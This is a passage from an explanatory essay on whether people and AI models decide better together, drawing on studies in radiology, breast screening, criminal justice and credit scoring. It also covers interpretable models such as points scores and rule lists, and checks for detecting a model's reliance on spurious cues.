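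An explanation that makes an answer easy to verify may still leave a wrong reason hidden. Fok and Weld think that whether an explanation faithfully describes the model is largely irrelevant to a single decision, because a valid path through a maze is valid however the AI found it. They accept that faithfulness may matter to someone who wants to know whether the model will work elsewhere.

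## Is a person with a model better than either alone?

A person who accepts some of a model's wrong advice may still decide better with the model than without it. Complementarity means that the person and the model do better together than either does alone. Giving the person the model's output and the final say does not guarantee complementarity, and a short formula shows why.

### What the person has to get right

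For a yes-or-no decision:

team accuracy = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)d

Here a is the model's accuracy, w is the share of its correct advice that the person wrongly overrides, and d is the share of its wrong advice that the person corrects. Suppose a is 90%, w is 5% and d is 30%. In 1,000 cases, the person wrongly overrides 45 of the model's 900 correct answers and corrects 30 of its 100 wrong ones. The team gets 885 right, 15 fewer than the model alone.

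The team beats the model only if (1 − a)d is greater than aw, which means d must be more than a/(1 − a) times w. In the table, w is 5% and d is 30%, so d is six times w, and only the model's accuracy changes. The person alone is right 80% of the time.

| Model's accuracy | Team's accuracy | d must be more than this many times w for the team to beat the model |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 93.7% | 49 |
| 90% | 88.5% | 9 |
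| 77% | 80.1% | 3.3 |
| 60% | 69.0% | 1.5 |

The 60% row could describe a hospital where a shortcut has stopped working but the staff still rely on the model as before. The team's accuracy has fallen from 88.5% to 69%, and the staff would do much better alone. The hospital could easily miss this if it compared the team only with the model, because the staff would seem to be adding nine points. To reach 80%, they would have to correct 57.5% of the wrong advice instead of 30%. In several of the experiments with deliberately wrong advice, people rejected only about half of it.

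When the model is 90% accurate, adding the person means 15 fewer correct answers in every 1,000, but if the model's accuracy has dropped to 60%, it means 90 more. On these numbers, keeping the person is worthwhile if the chance that the model has dropped this far is more than one in seven. A person can therefore be useful as insurance without any complementarity. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats beating both the person and the model working alone as the most demanding aim of human oversight, beyond catching errors and taking over when the system fails.

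How much a team could gain depends on whether the person and the model make different mistakes. If the model is right 90% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in only 2% of cases. Someone who always knew which to believe would then be right 98% of the time. If the person also gets wrong every case the model gets wrong, the team can't do better than the model's 90%. Their mistakes are likely to overlap when both work from the same X-ray. The person may have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history, but still has to know when to use it and when to defer to the model.

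### What the experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published from 2020 to 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scores, the paper reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, teams did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

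The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both (0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). The formula suggests part of the reason, since a weak model leaves people more mistakes to correct and fewer correct answers to change to wrong ones.

But the model's accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, and in two of them the AI was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task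 are also better at judging when to trust themselves, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

Teams also did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone on tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27), as they do in most decisions about diagnosis, bail and credit. On tasks where people created something, such as text or images, the average was positive (0.19) but could have been due to chance. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

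These averages are a poor guide to any one hospital. Many participants were crowdworkers or students, and the experiments differed so much that the few factors the researchers examined left most of the variation unexplained. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. The comparison with "the better of the two" also assumes that somebody knows which is better. After a model's shortcut fails, the doctor may be better while the hospital still thinks the model is.

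Another objection is that people had no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether each decision was right. Experiments with such feedback showed somewhat better teamwork, though the researchers call this tentative. Feedback does not always help. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiment learned the outcome after every patient and still ended up believing in meaningless labels.

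Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the work for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The results were similar: teams did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could be used for the second result, because the other experiments never tested the AI alone. Those experiments can show that AI helps people, but not whether the AI would do better without them.

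Sánchez reports that in a trial of GPT-4, physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians seem to have left much of the model's good advice unused. However, the cases were written descriptions, so the model was given facts that a doctor in a clinic would first have to gather.

The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the earlier analysis included just three experiments that divided the work in advance. But the finding raises the possibility that the usual arrangement, where a person sees the model's answer and then decides, is a bad way to combine the two.

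### Why radiologists gained nothing from a good model

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested 227 professional radiologists with and without help from an AI. The radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and the X-ray with both. The AI had access only to the X-ray. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference answers, so "accuracy" here means agreement with their combined opinion.

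The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. Its advice moved their estimates closer to its own but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. The researchers calculated that an ideal combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have reached an AUC of 0.88.

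The AI's advice had no effect on average because its gains and losses offset each other. The advice helped when the AI was confident that a patient did not have the condition. It did harm when the AI was uncertain, or when the radiologist would have been confident, without the advice, that the patient did not have the condition.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, which they call automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated the AI's evidence as if it were independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers fitted this model of how a radiologist's opinion changes:

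new log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × evidence from the AI

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a hazy patch on an X-ray and puts the chance at 50%. The AI gives 30%. That is higher than the usual 10%, so it looks like further evidence of disease, and the formula raises the radiologist's estimate to about 59%. But the AI was probably responding to the same hazy patch, which the radiologist has already counted. Someone who took this overlap into account would raise the estimate much less, and might well lower it, because the AI's probability was lower than the radiologist's. The radiologists did raise their estimates when the AI gave middling probabilities, while the researchers' ideal reader would have lowered them.

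Underweighting alone would be fairly harmless, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. Double counting can make good advice harmful. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most patients would be best diagnosed by the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few by a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more patients would benefit from having both.

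This can be consistent with the experiments in which doctors followed wrong advice too readily, because a radiologist can give the AI too little weight overall and still move towards it in the cases where it is unhelpful. The radiologists had seen only fifty examples of the AI's output before they began, and might do better after months with it. About half of them (48%) improved with the advice.

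*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) used part of the same data to derive a rule for sending each case to the AI, the radiologist or both. When the radiologist's time was assumed to cost nothing, choosing case by case scored only 0.025 higher, on a scale where 1 is perfect, than always using whichever of the three was best overall. When the assumed cost was high enough, the rule sent every case to the AI.

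### Handing over the uncertain cases

Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues compared ways of handing over cases between physicians and a model in *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023). They studied acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung injury that kills about 40% of patients and that doctors often miss. Nine physicians and a model separately judged up to 414 chest X-rays from 115 patients at one hospital, and the researchers then calculated how accurate different combinations of their judgments would have been.

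| Strategy | Accuracy | X-rays a physician must read |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 80.8% | 100% |
| Model alone | 84.7% | 0% |
| Physician, replaced by the model when the physician is unsure | 82.4% | 100% |
| Model, replaced by the physician when the model is unsure | 86.9% | 21% |
| Weighted average of the two | 87.1% | 100% |

Physicians and the model could complement each other because each was more accurate where the other was unsure. On the 21% of X-rays where the model was unsure, physicians were right 70% of the time and the model 60%. On the X-rays where physicians were unsure, the model was right 79% of the time and physicians 63%. However, physicians were unsure about only 5.6% of the X-rays, so asking for the model's help only then made little difference and left their confident mistakes uncorrected. The model's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes than the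 physicians' confidence was to theirs, mostly because a few physicians were badly overconfident.

These results were calculated, and no physician in the study worked with the model. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking of the better strategies is uncertain. The reference answers came from the same group of physicians, although the researchers left out each physician's own opinion when scoring that physician.

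Sending doctors only the cases the model is unsure about has a serious weakness if the model relies on a shortcut, because it can then be confident when it is wrong. In the invented example of the marked X-rays, the model was about 83% confident in its answers for half the patients at the second hospital, and most of those answers were wrong. Farzaneh and colleagues counted their model as unsure only when its predicted probability was between about 36% and 64%. Under that rule, no doctor would see those patients' X-rays. In the ordinary arrangement, a doctor reads every image and would at least have a chance to notice the problem.

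*Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study in which people and an AI worked on three difficult tasks, using examples unlike the AI's training data. The teams still did no better than the AI alone. This is discouraging because a person ought to be most useful on unfamiliar cases, although it is one study with an older generation of models.

### Breast screening

The best evidence that doctors with AI can outperform doctors without it comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and it marked suspicious spots for them.

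Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and did 44% less reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. AI did not lead to more false alarms, as 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear in both groups. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard-reading group, counting those that doctors found in the two years after screening as missed.

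The extra cancers found cannot all be counted as lives saved. With about 53,000 women in each group, radiologists with AI found roughly 74 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screening rounds (82 against 93), a difference that may be due to chance. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have surfaced later, so finding them early may help. Some may never have caused harm, but they still count as successes in the sensitivity figures. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

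MASAI also doesn't show complementarity, because no group had its mammograms read by AI alone. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did make that comparison. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). The radiologist may have added a little, but the intervals overlap, so the AI might have found as many cancers alone. Detection is also only part of the task, which includes deciding which women to call back.

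Results from routine screening agree with those of MASAI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and doctors recalled about the same share of women. Using a model alongside radiologists suits screening because most mammograms are normal. The model can sort them by risk, and the radiologists can spend their time on the riskier ones.

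### Overrides whose results nobody sees

A hospital can count how often its staff override a model, but the count does not show whether they were right to. With the 90% model, the person who overrides 5% of the correct advice and corrects 30% of the wrong advice departs from the model in 7.5% of all cases, and the team is right 88.5% of the time. A person who overrides 2% of the correct advice and corrects 57% of the wrong advice also departs from the model in 7.5% of cases, but that team is right 93.9% of the time.

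In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at a health system that was introducing an AI tool. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged in the first year, and 12% by the second. They may have learned the tool was usually right, or they may have stopped checking as carefully. The researchers say either explanation would fit.

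Patients' death rates stayed about the same, which makes a disaster unlikely. But death rates may not reveal the effect of a few changed diagnoses, and the study had not yet estimated what the tool had caused. Follow-up scans did not settle whether the radiologist or the tool was right. Some radiologists diagnosed a clot that the tool had not flagged, and when their patients had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the tool agreed 54% of the time that there was no clot. The radiologist might have been wrong at first, or the clot might have cleared.

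Even after years of use, some radiologists at this hospital rejected half of the tool's positive findings, while others rejected almost none. A single figure for radiologists working with the tool would have averaged over these differences.

Courts have an even harder problem, because detaining people hides what they would have done if released. In the earlier example of selective labels, 10% of the defendants the judge released missed their trial, and 16 of the 40 kept in jail would have missed theirs. That judge had learned something useful from seeing the defendants in person, so a judge with a risk score could do better than the score alone. But if only 4 of the 40, also 10%, would have missed their trial, the judge's impressions would have been worthless, and the court's records would be the same.

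Parole records have the same gap. Most of the New York prisoners in the Vera Institute's sample of denials had low risk scores, so the board had in effect overridden the scores. Because those prisoners stayed inside, nobody learned how many would have reoffended. Agarwal and colleagues call this problem, known as selective labels, a critical difficulty for research based on such records. They cite only a few studies, including Stevenson and Doleac (2019), that instead use natural experiments, in which an outside event changes who gets a score or which judge hears a case. They say this kind of research usually measures overall performance or how much people's responses vary, so it doesn't show how judges weigh a score against what they see for themselves.

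Lenders can check whether an officer was right to override a model only when the officer approves the loan. Suppose a loan officer approves 100 applicants whom the model would have refused because it estimated a 20% risk of default, and only 12 fail to repay. The officer probably knew something that was not in the file, such as that an applicant was about to start a better job. When the officer refuses someone the model would have approved, there is no loan, so nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. An officer who turns away good customers on a hunch leaves the same record as one who spots fraud. A lender that judges its officers only by the loans they approve may therefore conclude that their overrides are good even if their refusals are losing it good customers.

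### Skills that fade

The person's side of the formula can also change, though more slowly than a model's accuracy does when the model moves to a new hospital. The colonoscopy study suggests this, since doctors found fewer adenomas without AI after they had used it routinely. Sánchez calls the result only a signal, meaning that it raises a hypothesis to test. The study doesn't establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

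Even if the loss is real, a clinic that always uses AI may still come out ahead. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also reviews, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. The two studies had different patients and different starting rates, so the loss in one can't be subtracted from the gain in the other. But a loss of unaided skill doesn't harm patients when the software works and the doctor only has to confirm what it marks.

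Fading skill does more harm when the model fails. Suppose it lowers the share of wrong advice that people correct from 30% to 20%. If the model is 90% accurate, the team's accuracy falls from 88.5% to 87.5%, and a hospital would be unlikely to notice. If the model's accuracy has dropped to 60%, the team's falls from 69% to 65%. The staff would also be worse at working alone, so switching the model off would help less than it once would have. The colonoscopy study measured only what doctors found without the software, so it does not show whether they also became worse at finding what the software misses.

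Dividing the work could add to the problem. Under the most efficient strategy for detecting lung injury, physicians would read only about a fifth of the X-rays, the ones that were difficult for the model. They would get almost no practice on ordinary images, which they would have to read if the model broke down.

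## Would models that people can read solve the problem?

Heat maps and written reasons rarely helped people catch a model's mistakes. Rudin thinks developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Her case is strong for data with a clear meaning, such as age or missed payments, but weaker for images and text.

### The case against explaining black boxes

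Rudin argues that if a post hoc explanation reproduced a black box perfectly, a court could use the explanation and discard the black box. An imperfect explanation must be wrong about the black box in some cases. One that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a judge reading about one defendant can't tell whether the explanation is wrong in that case.

People might accept opaque models if they were much more accurate, but Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts. When her team predicted electrical grid failures in New York City from records going back to the 1890s, the methods differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly.

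Her view of explanations may be too harsh. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turned explanations into predictors and found only a small gap between them and the black box, so imperfect explanations can still capture most of what a model does. But that gap is an average, and the explanation a defendant gets for his own score could still be wrong.

### Points scores, rule lists and additive models

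A points score adds up whole numbers for a few facts about a person. Criminologists have used such scores since at least 1928, when one criminologist gave people points for being a "recent immigrant". Suppose a modern score gives 1 point for being under 25, 1 for having missed a court date and 2 for having more than three previous arrests. A total of 0 might mean a 5% risk of missing trial, 1 point 12%, 2 points 27%, 3 points 50% and 4 points 73%. A defendant could check the sum and show that a clerk's mistake about a missed court date had raised his estimated risk from 27% to 50%.

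Choosing the points is difficult. Rounding the weights of an ordinary regression tends to give an inaccurate score. If each of ten facts can get a whole number of points from −10 to 10, there are about 17 trillion possible scores. Rudin and her colleagues developed an algorithm, RiskSLIM, that finds the best one, or nearly the best, without trying them all.

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first that applies. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one from the Broward County data that ProPublica used to study COMPAS:

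1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest sum of error rate and a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin reports that the list has similar error rates to COMPAS. Anyone reading the list can see its oddities, such as predicting an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 20-year-old woman with three previous offenses. COMPAS may make equally odd predictions, but outsiders can't inspect it to find them.

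An additive model, like the readable pneumonia model, has a curve for each input. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes one built for home equity loans. One input is an outside estimate of the applicant's credit risk, where a higher number means lower risk.

| Outside estimate | Points towards default |
|---|---|
| Below 64 | +1.80 |
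| 64 to 70 | +1.02 |
| 71 to 75 | +0.27 |
| 76 to 80 | −0.33 |
| 81 or above | −1.09 |

The researchers constrained the curve so that a better estimate can never raise the predicted risk. Without such constraints, a lending model could penalise someone for having a longer credit history. However, the outside estimate is itself a score that combines several signs of risk, and a readable model can include a score like this without showing how it was calculated. Applicants who read the table would learn that 70 was too low, but not why they got 70.

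### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, held a public contest in explainable machine learning. Rudin says the organizers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. The data covered about 10,000 applications for home equity credit. It included 23 facts about each applicant and whether they fell at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, which about half did.

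Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, entered their additive model instead. They later compared it with other methods, using both the original inputs and inputs grouped into ranges like those in the table above.

| Method | AUC, original inputs | AUC, inputs cut into ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Their additive model | | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting | 0.782 | 0.800 |
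| Two-layer neural network | 0.750 | 0.800 |

With the original inputs, XGBoost beat logistic regression. Once the inputs were grouped into ranges, all four methods were within 0.006 of one another, much less than the usual variation between test samples (about 0.03). XGBoost's advantage had come from handling curved relationships, which a readable model could also handle. The additive model won FICO's Recognition Award.

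A team from IBM won first place, as Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021), also of IBM, describe in *AI Explainability 360*. Its model had only two rules, each with three conditions, and was right 72% of the time, against about 74% for the best model. But rules that give a yes or no are poor at ranking applicants. When Chen and colleagues ran the same type of rule model on the data, its AUC was only 0.62, so a lender that sets interest rates by risk would lose a lot by using it.

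The judging also favored short rules. FICO showed data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions and asked them to work out the predictions themselves. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%. This measures whether people can predict a model's output, which is different from noticing when the model is wrong.

### Why a readable model often exists

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which people give credible but conflicting accounts of a crime. D'Amour and colleagues treated it as a danger. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, also sees an advantage, because if there are many good models, some of them are probably readable.

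The argument starts with noise, meaning that the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. Two applicants can have identical files, yet one repays and the other doesn't. In a test on 1,000 applicants, a model that is right 74% of the time will typically score between about 72.6% and 75.4% by luck alone, so a test of that size can't reliably distinguish models whose accuracy differs by one percentage point.

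Noise also makes complicated models less accurate, because a flexible method fits random variation in its training data and then does worse on new cases. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that analysts respond by using simpler models, and that a larger share of simpler models are about equally good. Suppose a complex model gives applicants aged 40, 41, 42 and 43 risks of 31%, 29%, 32% and 30%. A model that gives them all 30.5% is simpler, and no test of realistic size would show that it was worse.

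*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, a simpler accurate model exists if the set of good models is large enough. That model may still be too complex for a doctor or judge to follow, and finding it can take a lot of computing.

This theory also helps explain why approximating a black box is harder than replacing it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that imitating an already chosen model generally reduces accuracy. An explanation of the complex model above has to reproduce its predictions of 31%, 29%, 32% and 30%, even if the differences between them mean nothing, while a readable replacement only has to predict who repays.

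If many models are equally good, though, a person's result may depend on which one an official happened to choose. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examined this using more than 17,500 releases from prisons in Catalonia. Similarly accurate models agreed about individual prisoners much more often than in the theoretical worst case. When the models disagree, Singh and Castillo propose giving the prisoner the lowest risk that any model assigns. This gives prisoners the benefit of the doubt, but it will also lower the scores of some who go on to reoffend.

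### How much accuracy do readable models lose?

Recent comparisons mostly find that readable models lose little or no accuracy. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used an American telephone survey of 442,067 people to compare how well ten models predicted who had ever had a heart attack. The ten included a readable additive model, the explainable boosting machine, and large pretrained networks designed for data in tables. All ten had an AUC of about 0.89, as dozens of earlier studies had reported.

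Two of the inputs, a diagnosis of angina or heart disease and a chest scan, often follow a heart attack. When the researchers removed them, every model's AUC fell by about 0.05, far more than the 0.001 that then separated the readable model (0.843) from the best black box (0.844). The black box took 19 minutes to score about 88,000 people, while the readable model took a tenth of a second.

With a single cutoff for everyone, the readable model also missed women more often than men, catching 75% of the women who had had a heart attack and 89% of the men. Because they could read the model, the researchers could see that sex affected the result through its combinations with age, general health and smoking. They cut the gap to about one percentage point by editing those parts of the model and adjusting the baseline for each sex. But separate cutoffs for men and women worked about as well, even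 for XGBoost, so closing the gap did not require a readable model.

Other comparisons favor black boxes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the black box reached an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model. If each of 1,000 pairs contained one person with the outcome and one without, the black box would rank about 17 more pairs correctly. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) found that XGBoost predicted which hospital patients would fall better than a readable score did, although the readable score was much better than the hospital's existing tool.

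In credit, *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 points of AUC, a difference that would matter to a lender. But the benchmark came before two methods that *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) singles out as promising, the explainable boosting machine (2019) and penalised logistic tree regression (2022).

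The size of the loss therefore depends on which readable model a developer tries. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. On yes-or-no predictions, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't predict which would do well. A developer who tries one readable method and finds it worse than a black box may have picked the wrong one.

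The evidence from criminal justice is less direct. Singh and Castillo's points scores were significantly more accurate than RisCanvi, the risk tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. But RisCanvi is also a fairly simple model, and Singh and Castillo had 17 times as much data as its developers. They also made progress in rehabilitation lower a prisoner's score, a constraint that Louisiana's TIGER score lacks.

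### Do people catch more mistakes with a readable model?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw its formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. The predictions were the same in every group, so any difference came from how the researchers presented the model.

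People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at working out what the model would predict, the skill the FICO judges rewarded. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants did, though following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

The researchers then showed them an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. Everyone who had a model overestimated the price, and those who could see the formula corrected its prediction less than those who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

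The researchers suspect that the formula's details distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before seeing the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the fourth, people who saw a message pointing out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

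The participants were not property experts, and the experiments covered one simple type of model and one kind of decision. Doctors who know what to look for might make better use of a formula. But the results are a reason not to assume that a readable model will make its users more alert.

The researchers themselves found the flaw by reading the formula, which put too much value on bathrooms, and they designed the unusual apartments to exploit it. A readable model may therefore help someone inspecting it before use more than someone applying it to case after case. The 1990s pneumonia team found the asthma rule during such an inspection. A doctor at the bedside might gain more from giving an opinion before seeing the model's, or from a warning that a patient is unusual.

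### Images and free text

A pixel has no meaning by itself. A score that gives points for individual pixels would be easy to read but useless, because shifting an X-ray slightly would change the total. Similarly, a score that gives points for the word "pneumonia" would give them to a report that reads "no sign of pneumonia".

Rudin accepts that complex neural networks dominate in images and language. She attributes this to a lack of noise. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so there are fewer equally good models to choose from. Medical images fall somewhere in between, since a doctor may clearly see a fracture on an X-ray but can't tell from it whether the patient will be alive in a year.

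She also thinks that image networks can be partly readable, and describes prototype networks, which compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, the network might match its head and throat to those of known sparrows, then add up the similarities. The network actually calculates its answer from these matches, and so far such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they came from.

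If a prototype network for collapsed lungs relied on chest drains, a radiologist might see a drain among its prototypes. Cues that affect the whole image would be harder to spot. If the network relied on one hospital's X-rays being sharper, a prototype could look like ordinary lung, and the radiologist would see that two patches matched but not that sharpness was the reason.

In a concept bottleneck model, a network estimates a list of features that doctors have names for, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart, and a simpler model makes the diagnosis from those estimates alone. A doctor who sees that the network has wrongly reported fluid can correct the error and get a new diagnosis. But someone has to label the features in the training images, and the model loses any useful information that isn't on the list. The network that estimates the features is still a black box. It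 could learn to report fluid whenever it detects a chest drain, and the diagnosis would then seem to rest on a sound medical reason.

### Bad labels and secret formulas

A readable model can have a bad proxy label, just as the healthcare algorithm did when it predicted cost instead of need. The heart attack models learned from people who had survived an attack and knew about it. A doctor screening patients wants to know who will have one, including those who would die of it, and the models' curves don't show the difference.

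Prison records can also mislead. In Catalonia, people sometimes return to prison for a crime they committed before their first sentence, so not every return is reoffending. Singh and Castillo worked with sentencing specialists to turn the legal rules into a program that labels each case, and refined it until its labels matched the specialists' labels. Someone who read only the finished points score couldn't tell whether they had done this.

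An owner can also keep a readable model secret, as seems to have happened with COMPAS. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the contest paper on the additive model, Chen and colleagues doubt that FICO would want to release such a model even if one existed. They describe a consumer whose credit report lists low card use as a strength and having fewer than five accounts as a risk. Because the formula is secret, the consumer can't tell whether opening another account would help.

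Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to use a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. To make up for lost licence fees, a public body or charity could pay developers a lump sum and publish the model. Her weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would burden sellers little and show buyers how much accuracy they gain from the black box. But sellers would have a strong incentive to compare it with a weak interpretable model, and buyers would struggle to notice because the best method varies so much from one dataset to the next.

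## How can wrong reasons be found before harm is done?

For images and text, buyers may have no accurate model that people can read, so they need ways to find a black box's faults before it affects anyone. They can change its inputs and see whether its answer changes, or search inside it for the features it uses. They can also test whether the people reviewing its answers would catch a mistake.

### Seven tests of one model

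Suppose a hospital is considering a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Nobody there knows that its output depends mostly on chest drains. The developer tested it on 1,000 held-out X-rays, 100 of which showed a collapsed lung. The model caught 86 of those and wrongly flagged 70 of the other 900. The numbers here are invented.

| Check | Result | Does the fault show? |
|---|---|---|
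| External validation at a hospital that also uses drains | Catches 85 of 100 | No |
| Results by sex | Catches 52 of 60 men and 34 of 40 women | No |
| Results by presence of a drain | Catches 76 of 80 with a drain and 10 of 20 without | Yes |
| Painting the drain out of the 80 X-rays of collapsed lungs that show one | Catches 42 of the 80, down from 76 | Yes |
| Covering the whole chest | Flags 9% of collapsed lungs and 9% of the others | No |
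| Silent running on first X-rays in the emergency department | Catches 21 of 40 | Yes |
| Monitoring all X-rays after release | Catches about 86% each month | No |

The model passes external validation because the second hospital uses drains too. If it had relied on a label that only the first hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays, external validation would probably have exposed the problem. Many developers skip external validation. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 21 studies of AI in cardiovascular intensive care, about 75% of which had no external validation.

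Results by subgroup reveal the fault only if someone thinks to check the right subgroup. Abdelqader and colleagues want developers to report performance by age, sex, race, language, insurance status, disability, other illnesses and site. Reporting all of these would still not reveal this fault, because the list doesn't include drains. The fault is also harder to detect when a subgroup is small. Catching 10 of 20 untreated patients is clearly worse than catching 76 of 80 treated ones, but if the model had caught 17 of the 20, the hospital might well have attributed the difference to chance.

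Painting out a suspected cue is a more direct test, but the edit itself can distort the result. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026), Muhumuza and Kalenzi covered the text in the corner of chest X-rays with a flat grey patch. The part of the network they were studying responded to the corner even more strongly, probably because the patch stood out. Filling the area with realistic texture avoided this. A tester should also make an equally large edit to an irrelevant part of the image, to measure how much editing alone changes the output.

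Covering the chest in the image removes the true signal. If a model still did well, it would have to be using something else, as the language models did when they answered exam questions without the images. But this check is misleading here because the drain lies across the chest, so the cover hides it along with the lungs. When the model falls to guessing, it seems to have been reading the lungs, even if it was relying on the drain. Software could instead redraw only the collapsed part as healthy lung and leave the drain, but that edit is much harder to make convincingly.

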